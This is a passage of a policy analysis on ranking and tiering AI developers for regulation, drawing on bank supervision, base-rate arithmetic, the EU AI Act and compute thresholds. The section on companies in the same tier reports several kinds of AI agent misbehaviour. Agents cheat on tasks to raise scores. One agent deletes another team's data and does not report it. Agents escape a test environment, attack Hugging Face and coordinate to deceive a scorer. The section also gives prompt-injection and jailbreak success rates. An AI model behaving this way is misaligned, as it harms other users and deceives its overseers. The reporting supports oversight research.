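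However, standardising is also a judgement, because it treats a typical gap of about four index points as equal in importance to a typical gap of 1.5 million chips. Nobody has shown that these two gaps carry the same risk.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the Basel Committee's procedure would suit AI. The Committee scores whole corporate groups, so a bank can't lower its score by moving business to a subsidiary. It collects data from more than twice as many banks as it lists, so it can see which ones are approaching the cutoff. It also publishes the formula and the totals, which lets a bank work out how a decision would affect its score. Some banks use this to shrink their positions just before the reporting date, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. An AI regulator could also copy the empty top tier and the limits on officials' judgement.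 In 2021 the Committee replaced its three-yearly review of the method with continuous monitoring (*G-SIB assessment methodology review process*, 2021), and a method for ranking AI companies would need to be monitored at least as closely.

The arithmetic is harder to copy because it needs a reliable world total for each indicator. Banks already report most of the amounts in standardised accounts, and those with more than €200 billion in exposures must publish all 13 indicators. AI regulators have rough estimates of who has the chips and a few official counts of users. They don't know how many products rely on each model, which they would need to measure interconnectedness, or what share of a vital task, such as processing insurance claims, depends on one supplier. A US regulator has little power to make a Chinese developer report, and one missing company distorts every other company's score.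 If Google's chips were missing from the five-company total, OpenAI's share would rise from 16% to 30%.

Shares are also a poor way to measure dangerous capabilities. The sampled banks' total exposures rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, but a bank that grew at the same pace would have kept the same size score. Similarly, if every leading developer's models became able to help with a biological weapon in the same year, their relative scores might not change. Shares also make no sense on a scale without a natural zero. Epoch AI set two models at 130 and 150 for convenience, and could have set them at 1,130 and 1,150, which would have changed their shares.

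The bank method therefore suits harms from dependence on a few companies better than it suits misuse. Its categories describe how a bank's failure would spread to others, but a small AI company can be dangerous even if it never fails and no one depends on it.

### Missing data

A regulator has to decide how to score a company when some of its data is missing. Suppose Y, whose true average under equal weights is 58.3, keeps its compute secret. Counting the missing score as zero lowers Y's average to 41.7 and drops it from first place to last. Averaging only the two known scores gives 62.5, and assuming the worst possible score, 100, gives 75.

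Scoring an undisclosed indicator as zero rewards secrecy. So does placing a company in a higher tier only if it meets every condition, when officials treat an unknown condition as unmet. Leaving the indicator out is only slightly better, because companies that do badly on a measure have the most reason to withhold it. Toh and Jain offer a better model, in which unproven safety can move a system up a tier until its developer supplies the evidence, so a company with a reassuring figure has a reason to disclose it.

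This would be unfair when a company cannot know the answer, such as how many people use a model it has published for download. In that case, the regulator should estimate a range and check whether the company's tier changes within it. Dropping reach for every company because it is hard to measure would be worse. The OECD handbook cautions that ignoring dimensions that are difficult to measure can lead to inappropriate policies.

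### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose the regulator adds research spending as a fourth indicator and, because chips are expensive, each company gets the same score for spending as for compute. The new averages are 65.0 for X, 56.3 for Y and 46.3 for Z. The regulator has learned nothing new, but X has overtaken Y because compute is in effect counted twice and now makes up half the score instead of a third.

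The bank method deals with this by fixing the weight of each category. When the Committee added trading volume to the substitutability category, it split underwriting's existing weight between the two indicators, so the category still counted for 20%. Putting compute and spending in one category with a fixed weight would restore Y's lead. Two measures of the same thing are still useful, because comparing them can reveal a false figure.

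Duplicate indicators matter less under the other rules. If compute and spending always flagged the same companies, requiring both would give the same result as requiring either. Two indicators can also move together because a real danger causes both, so the OECD handbook allows designers to correct for a correlation or to keep it as part of what they are measuring.

### False precision

Y leads X by 1.7 points under equal weights, but the two would tie if X's true compute score were 95 instead of 90. Few AI indicators are accurate to within five points out of 100, so the regulator should treat X, Y and Z as equal on this ranking. Printing the averages to a decimal place makes them look more precise than they are.

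Averaging ordinal scores can also mislead, because these scores give only an order. Toh and Jain rate autonomy from 0 to 4, but level 4 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as level 2, and each step may not add the same risk. Relabelling the levels 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 would preserve their order but could reverse a ranking based on averages. Rules that depend only on whether a system has reached a given level avoid this problem. Broad tiers also help, as long as officials look more closely at companies near a boundary.

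### One ranking or three

Misuse, loss of control and systemic dependence are different enough to justify separate rankings. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, loss of control means AI acting in ways that nobody can stop or correct, and systemic dependence means too many people and businesses relying on the same supplier. As a crude illustration, the last column uses capability for misuse, compute for loss of control and reach for dependence:

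| Risk | Indicators that matter most | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests of dangerous abilities, who can get the model | Y, X, Z |
| Loss of control | Compute for AI research, autonomy, ability to automate research | X, Y, Z |
| Systemic dependence | Reach, critical uses, difficulty of replacement | Z, Y, X |

Each company comes first in one ranking. An inspector could not tell from a combined score of 58 whether to test company Y's model for help with cyberattacks or ask about the company's plans for an outage. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favoured separate risk thresholds for different harms, and widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

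The OECD handbook describes a long-running argument among statisticians about whether to combine indicators into a single figure. Supporters believe a single figure can capture something real and attracts the attention of journalists and politicians. Opponents would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. For a regulator, the opponents have the better case. A regulator is already interested in the subject, and a single figure can hide a serious problem and make the remedy harder to find.

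Three rankings are harder to act on than one, because the same small staff has to cover all of them. An office that could examine six companies closely might take the top two from each list. Some companies would probably be on more than one list, since a company like OpenAI has very capable models, a lot of compute and an enormous audience. Any spare places could go to the companies that rank third. This applies the highest-score rule to a company's rank on each list, so the office doesn't have to decide how many users are equivalent to a dangerous capability.

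Within each list, the rule for combining indicators should match how the harm happens. Misuse requires both a dangerous model and someone able to get it, so a high score for danger should not make up for a zero for access, or the reverse. Access should include theft. Otherwise, a developer could get off the list by keeping a dangerous model private, even if it guarded the model badly. For dependence, an outage at a supplier that is hard to replace or a hidden fault in a widely used product can do serious damage on its own, so the risk of either should be enough for a flag.

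## If an organisation is flagged, how likely is it to be high-risk?

Even with a good indicator, most of the companies at the top of a list may be harmless, because harmless organisations usually far outnumber dangerous ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has 200 AI organisations and 10 of them are high-risk. An indicator flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 190. These numbers are invented.

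| | High-risk | Not high-risk | Total | Share that is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 | 1% |
| All | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |

Only 8 of the 27 flagged organisations, or 30%, are high-risk. The indicator is still very informative, because a flagged organisation is about 25 times as likely to be high-risk as an unflagged one.

Working with odds gives the same result. Before any flag, the odds that an organisation is high-risk are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. The indicator flags 80% of high-risk organisations and 10% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds by eight, giving 8 to 19. With an equally accurate indicator, about 7% of flagged organisations would be high-risk if only 2 of the 200 were, and about 73% if 50 were. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct on a short list of leading developers than on a register of every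 company that sells AI, provided that high-risk organisations are more common on the short list.

Suppose reviewers then examine the 27 flagged organisations and are right 90% of the time. On average, they confirm 7.2 of the 8 high-risk organisations and wrongly confirm 1.9 of the 19 others, so 79% of the 9.1 they confirm are high-risk. They also wrongly clear an average of 0.8 high-risk organisations, so the two stages together miss 2.8 of the original 10.

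The 79% depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the indicator. If they relied on the information that produced the flags, they could confirm all 27 flags, and the share would stay at 30%. Reviewers looking at a company flagged for its training compute should therefore test its models and inspect its security rather than recount its training operations.

Reviews of this kind take a lot of work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, and it covered one main question. Reviewing 27 organisations at that rate would take roughly 16 person-years.

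### The cost of a stricter threshold

A regulator can reduce the number of false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the dangerous organisations. The middle row here is the example above, and the other two use further invented figures:

| Threshold | Flagged | High-risk among them | Share confirmed by review that is high-risk | High-risk missed after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
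| Loose | 66 | 9 (14%) | 59% | 1.9 of 10 |
| Original | 27 | 8 (30%) | 79% | 2.8 of 10 |
| Strict | 9 | 5 (56%) | 92% | 5.5 of 10 |

A regulator that wanted to avoid embarrassing mistakes would choose the strict threshold, because it would rarely flag a harmless organisation. But that threshold would also miss more than half of the high-risk organisations, and nobody would notice until one of them caused harm.

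The loose threshold misses the fewest high-risk organisations, but 66 reviews at METR's rate would take about 40 person-years, a year's work for the entire safety unit of the EU's AI Office. A shorter check before the full review, such as a questionnaire and a day of standard tests, could remove the obvious false alarms.

### Nobody knows the real figures

Nobody knows how many AI organisations are high-risk, how many of those any indicator would flag or how often reviewers would be right. Bank supervisors can check whether their indicators flagged the banks that later failed. The worst AI harms are rare or have not happened yet, so AI regulators have no list of known cases to check against.

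Reviewing a small random sample of unflagged organisations gives only a rough estimate of how many high-risk ones were missed. Suppose the regulator in the example reviews 30 of the 173 unflagged organisations at random, makes no mistakes and finds none that are high-risk. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with up to about 14 high-risk organisations among the 173, although the true number is 2.

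The share of flagged organisations that are high-risk also depends on what "high-risk" means. If it means having a model close to the best in the world, nearly every organisation flagged for a high score on a capability index will qualify. If it means being more likely than not to contribute to 50 deaths in the coming year, perhaps none will. A usable definition has to specify the kind of harm, how likely it must be, over what period, and whether to take safeguards into account.

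The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", but this has not settled which organisations count as high-risk. Hacker and colleagues review earlier criticism that the term mixes technical risk, social risk and uncertainty, and that the duties attached to it may give only an appearance of control. They also describe a "convergence problem" identified by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model a systemic risk legitimately but reach incompatible results, with no principled way to choose between them. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about which ten organisations are high-risk, in which case 90% accuracy would have no clear meaning.

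### Companies in the same tier behave differently

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each have access to the equivalent of at least hundreds of thousands of top-end chips, so any plausible threshold for compute access would put them in the same tier, even though their AI agents behave very differently.

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which is cheating to complete a task or raise a score. The company gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios, recorded the share of runs in which each agent cheated, and averaged the results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting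 this.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

No single cheating rate describes Google as an organisation, because its models' rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between Grok and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google would rank third of the four companies if a regulator judged each by its best model, and last if it judged each by its worst.

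The order also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the hardest to attack with prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attacks succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two Gemini 4 models, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

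Gray Swan thinks that cheating on ordinary tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher, as Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. That supports Gray Swan's view, but it doesn't show that a model with a cheating rate of 8% is twice as dangerous as one with a rate of 4%.

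A good score for a company's latest model doesn't show that the company is low-risk. OpenAI's models cheat least, but in July 2026 its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Around 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

The small differences in the table are unreliable. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are reasons to want another tester to repeat the results, though they don't make the results wrong.

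The tracker also measures how often attempts to get forbidden help succeed despite a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and about a 95% chance against Neon.

### What the companies have promised

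Written safety commitments vary less than cheating rates, and nearly all are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study first posted in December 2025 and since revised, scores twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs itself. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a framework earns less for "we may consider" than for "we will".

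| Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores are not surprising. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance. Only Anthropic describes in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies score zero for involving internal auditors.

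Resources do not explain the order. Microsoft and Amazon could afford any risk department they wanted, yet both score below G42, a much smaller company from the United Arab Emirates. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which may have made it a better match for SaferAI's criteria.)

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly, while a careless one could score well by writing an excellent document and ignoring it. SaferAI mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's is based on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

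SaferAI did not score six of the eleven companies in the August capability table, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, because it assessed only companies that had published a framework under commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu (Z.ai) made the commitments but had not published a framework.

Compute, capability and reach don't show whether an agent cheats when it could do the job honestly, or whether a company has decided in advance when it would stop. Those are matters of conduct and safeguards, which a second-stage review should examine because they are different evidence from the flag.

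### Harm from companies below every threshold

Some organisations that no developer tier would flag have already been involved in serious harm. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot, though nobody can prove that. Chai Research, a small start-up, had built the chatbot on GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a six-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

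Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, has only a few dozen employees and no general-purpose model. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and he spent almost a week in jail. A Louisiana sheriff's office had relied on a match from Clearview's software.

A small company can also have a model with a catastrophic use. In 2022, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, disclosed that its software had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours after its scientists set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. The list included known nerve agents. The scientists ran the experiment as a warning and made none of the molecules. Heavier computing requirements would not have stopped them, because they used the company's own server.

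Whether these companies count as missed cases again depends on how "high-risk" is defined. A scheme meant to prevent catastrophes can reasonably leave out Chai and Clearview, which other rules may cover. The EU's tiers for uses restrict face recognition by the police, and the AI Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, as Clearview did. But Hacker and colleagues find it unclear why manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since weaker models that are widely used can cause the same disruption. If the definition included those harms, the developer tiers would miss many companies.

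### How exporters and banks treat red flags

Other fields have had to decide how people should respond to warning signs that are usually false alarms. Guidance from the US Commerce Department tells exporters to watch for "red flags", such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers or a buyer who won't say what a product is for. A red flag creates a duty to ask questions, which the exporter may not avoid by choosing not to find out. If the answers explain the oddity, the sale can go ahead; otherwise, the exporter should refrain from the sale or take the matter to the department.

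Banks follow a similar procedure to detect money laundering. A computer picks out unusual transactions, an employee looks into them, and the bank files a report with the US Treasury about any that still seem suspicious. US law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report. The manual for US bank examiners warns that a red flag is not by itself evidence of a crime.

Most of these flags lead to no further action. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, published a survey of its members. The members had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, so roughly 4% of alerts led to a report. Law enforcement then followed up on a median of about 4% of the reports. The group wanted lighter rules, and a report can be useful without follow-up, but these figures suggest that the 30% in the invented example is generous.

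Two features of these systems would suit AI. Each flag leads to a specific question, so the reviewer knows what would clear it. For instance, a flag for a build-up of chips should prompt a request for the company's research plans and customer contracts. The reviewer also records why the flag was cleared, so someone can check the decision later. However, an AI regulator may see only a few dozen companies, so it would have far fewer cases to learn from than banks, which process millions of transactions.

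### Contesting the EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act turns a flag into a legal presumption, which the company can try to rebut. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out what happens next:

1. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it fails to do so and the Commission finds out, the Commission may designate the model itself.
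2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk.
4. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

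Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the provider has the burden of proof. This is sensible, because the provider has the test results and the Commission doesn't. It also means doubtful cases end up in the upper tier.

The two weeks start once the provider knows that its model will pass the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that developers allocate their computing in advance, so this can happen before training ends. But a challenge has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the finished model can't be tested until training is over.

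If Company B, the invented firm with a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, commits its chips in March and finishes training in June, it must notify the Commission in March. Any argument it makes then has to be a forecast, perhaps based on smaller models trained in the same way. High-impact capabilities have to match those of the most advanced models, so B would have a reasonable case if the forecast put its model 20 points below the leader on the Epoch index, about as far behind as Mistral's best model was in August. Good safeguards would probably not help B, because they don't change the model's capabilities.

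Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a company in B's position, and it doesn't suspend the company's duties in the meantime. It also provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated, so a provider whose arguments failed at step 3 has no equivalent right to return with new evidence six months later, although it could presumably challenge the rejection in court.

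The US state laws have no such procedure, and arguably need none, because they put a company in a tier without presuming that it is dangerous. Company A can't escape its duties in California by proving that its model is harmless, but those duties are light.

### What a public label does

Under the EU's procedure, Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. Companies could object that the list stigmatises them. Customers, insurers and investors may read "systemic risk" as a finding, although the Commission may only have accepted a notification about compute. In the worked example, a public list that called every flagged organisation "high-risk" would be wrong about 19 of 27. A list limited to those that reviewers had confirmed would still be wrong about one in five.

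Labels in finance have had measurable effects. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold of the IMF estimated in 2021 that going on the list reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. That penalty may be fair when the task force has examined a country's controls and found them weak, but a similar one would be harsh for an organisation flagged only for passing a threshold.

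Being labelled high-risk can also benefit an organisation. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt found in 2015 that new rules for the world's most systemically important banks lowered those banks' market value, but that being officially named as one partly offset the loss. One explanation is that investors expected governments to rescue any bank on the list. No one has promised to rescue an AI company, but a start-up might well like being on an official list beside OpenAI and Google, and a hospital might assume that a listed model has passed an inspection.

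People may also assume that an unlisted company is safe. In the worked example they would usually be right, because only 1% of the unflagged organisations are high-risk. But a company's absence from the list is not evidence that it is safe from harms the indicator doesn't measure. A parent who checked the EU's list before letting a child use a companion app would learn nothing about the app, because the list covers the most capable models and an app that uses a small model may still be dangerous.

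SaferAI cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But the same pressure can lead a company to write promises for show. Ratings also encourage better behaviour only if that behaviour can improve the rating. A developer can raise its framework score by appointing a risk officer, but it can't leave a compute tier by improving its security, so publishing the tier gives it no reason to make that improvement.

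Keeping tiers secret would be a poor solution, because an AI tier carries legal duties and the public can't tell whether a company is meeting them without knowing that it has them. Banks can keep their suspicions from customers because a report has few consequences unless the authorities act on it. A regulator can reduce the stigma of a tier by naming it after the fact that triggers it, such as "trained a model above 10^25 FLOP", and publishing the date and result of any review beside it. The regulator should keep uninvestigated flags confidential and describe companies outside the tiers as unassessed, unless it has examined them.

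## How quickly does a tier assignment go out of date?

A tier reflects the organisation as it was when reviewers gathered their evidence. It can go out of date because the organisation changes, an indicator comes to mean something different, or the field changes while the threshold stays the same. Each problem needs its own remedy. Retesting a company's models can update an old score, for example, but an outdated threshold has to be revised.

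### Companies that change between reviews

METR's latest survey of public models gives a general pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6):

| Time since the last review | Growth in task length |
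|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 24 months | About 100 times |

A yearly review can miss a tenfold increase in the length of tasks that the best models can handle, and a quarterly review can miss a 1.8-fold increase. A company whose models handle tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. The trend also describes the best models on the market, and a particular company's models may not improve for months and then improve sharply.

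The jumps at Anthropic have come close together. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training one of its three unreleased models in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. A regulator that had tested everything Anthropic had on 30 June would have been three models behind by the end of October. Employees using the most capable of these models estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People judge their own productivity badly, so the figure of 12 deserves little weight, but a doubling within months suggests that the company's way of working was changing too.

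OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, said the time between model generations is "measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

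Safeguards also change, in both directions. OpenAI's documented working time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, with much of the growth coming after the Hugging Face attack in July. In October, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. A June assessment would have missed both developments.

METR's trend may exaggerate how fast useful abilities grow. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The level of ability differed too, as OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. Even so, a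 success rate that doubles in seven months is enough to make a yearly assessment out of date.

Small changes can also reorder a ranking. In the August table of Epoch scores, only 3.4 points separated Moonshot, in third place, from xAI, in eighth. The best scores had been rising by about 3.5 points a quarter, so one ordinary release could have brought xAI level with Moonshot.

### Last year's revenue

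The state laws build in a delay of their own, because they count revenue over the preceding calendar year.

A developer's revenue can far exceed the threshold before its tier changes. According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue rose from about $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025. If California's law had been in force throughout 2025, Anthropic would have stayed in the lower tier all year, even though it earned more than nine times the threshold.

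A company that just misses the revenue threshold waits longer to be reclassified. DeepSeek's revenue was running at $1 billion a year by September 2026, but its total for the calendar year may come to about $490 million. If it does, DeepSeek will remain below the threshold throughout 2027, however much it earns that year. The earliest it could join the upper tier is January 2028, and only if one of its models also passes the compute threshold. That would be sixteen months after its revenue reached twice the required rate. At METR's pace, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 22-fold in that time.

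The delay also affects companies that shrink. A company whose sales collapse in January keeps its upper-tier duties until December, which is expensive for the company but less worrying for everyone else.

### What 10^26 operations can buy

By contrast, a model's training compute (the number of operations used to train it) doesn't change once training is over, but what it indicates about the model's abilities depends on when the training took place.

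Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost of reaching a given performance to chips that do more computation per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They say this fall in cost has an "access effect", in which more developers can afford any given level of performance, and a "performance effect", in which each developer gets more performance for the same money.

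*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, estimates how much of this comes from algorithms. Its model of capability is

C = k ln(F) + b

where C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the paper uses three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta used the same methods at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

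At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute needed will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about fifteen months. A developer that never increased its compute, such as the invented Company E, would still improve at slightly more than half the pace of the leaders.

The estimate is very uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly gain, using only the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold one, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which may be wrong. But Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations is hard to explain without large gains in efficiency.

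Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. Company A's run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs about $280 million at the rental price used earlier. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled roughly every two years. If that trend continued and algorithms improved sixfold a year, somebody could match A's model two years later for about $4 million.

### A fixed threshold in a moving field

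When the Biden administration set its threshold at 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had used that many. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass the threshold, in February 2025. The Center cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

So far the count looks low against that forecast. Mondaq's account of the Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, describes only "a handful" of models above the threshold. If "by 2027" means the start of that year, the number would have to grow several-fold in six months to meet it. Nobody can check the count properly, because most developers keep their totals secret. The forecast for 2030 could also prove too high if efficient methods let developers stay at the frontier with smaller runs, although that would not mean fewer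 dangerous models.

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, predicted that the leaked Anthropic draft bill, which sets a fixed threshold of 10^25, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. In the same post of 17 October 2026, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

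Falling prices support the "eventually" in Sacks's prediction. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the same rental price, and would cost $7 million in two years if chips kept improving at their historical pace. Many start-ups can raise that much. But a developer above the compute threshold would still escape most duties if the bill kept the financial tests that Anthropic proposed in June. Sacks's prediction is much better supported if the bill relies on compute alone. Anthropic has since promised changes for a different reason. Safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

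The Center for Data Innovation makes a broader complaint, which is that a fixed compute threshold becomes too wide and too narrow at once. This sounds contradictory, but the threshold is doing two jobs. One is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, and the other is to single out the few leading developers. As algorithms improve, the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls. Meanwhile the leaders' largest runs have been getting bigger, by about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. A threshold that started at 10^26 would have to move in opposite directions to keep doing both jobs:

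| Purpose | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a fixed ability (sixfold efficiency gains) | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Single out the leaders (fourfold growth in runs) | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

After two years the two figures differ by a factor of nearly 600. A threshold left at 10^26 would miss developers that had reached the dangerous ability with less compute, and would cover many that were no longer near the frontier. Raising the threshold would miss more of the dangerous developers, and lowering it would cover more of those behind the frontier.

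The Center for Data Innovation says the extra companies' models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, but that doesn't follow from their trailing the leaders. A developer that uses 10^26 operations in 2028 with up-to-date methods should get a better model than anyone could have trained with 10^26 in 2023. If the 2023 threshold marked a dangerous level of capability, the newcomer's model has reached it too. The Center's objection holds if the original threshold was too low, the newcomer uses wasteful methods, or society has built defences in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues consider defences plausible in cybersecurity, where the leaders' models could find and fix weaknesses before weaker models exploit them, but warn that biology may favour the attacker.

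### How long a bank rating lasts

Nobody has measured how quickly an assessment of an AI company loses its value, but researchers have done so for banks.

US examiners visit a bank, inspect its loans and books, and rate its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. The overall rating, known at the time of the study below as a CAMEL rating, runs from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail). In *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther tested whether these ratings or a statistical model better distinguished banks that would fail from those that would survive. The model used only the accounts banks file every quarter, and the study covered 1988 to 1992, when US banks were failing in large numbers. Once a rating was more than two quarters old, the model was usually more accurate.

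However, in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (1999), Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez found that a bank's previous rating helped to predict its next one for six to twelve quarters, even after allowing for everything in the public accounts. They used examinations from 1989 to 1995. The two results are compatible because an examiner's private knowledge can add information for up to three years, even though fresh accounts are a better single guide after six months.

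An AI assessment probably goes out of date sooner than a bank rating. A bank's loans take years to go bad, while a developer can replace its best model in a few weeks. AI regulators also have no equivalent of the quarterly accounts that outperformed old bank ratings. Eight months after an examination, a bank supervisor can still check last quarter's figures, but an AI regulator may have only press releases.

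### Tidying up for the reporting date

Companies that know when they will be measured have time to prepare. Banks often do this, and supervisors call it window dressing.

Benjamin Munyan's *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), a working paper for the US Office of Financial Research, used confidential data on a market where banks borrow cash for short periods against securities. At the end of each quarter, non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from this market, about a tenth of its size, to look safer in their reports. These banks mostly reported their position as of the last day of the quarter. US banks had to report averages, so they had much less to gain from a one-day reduction.

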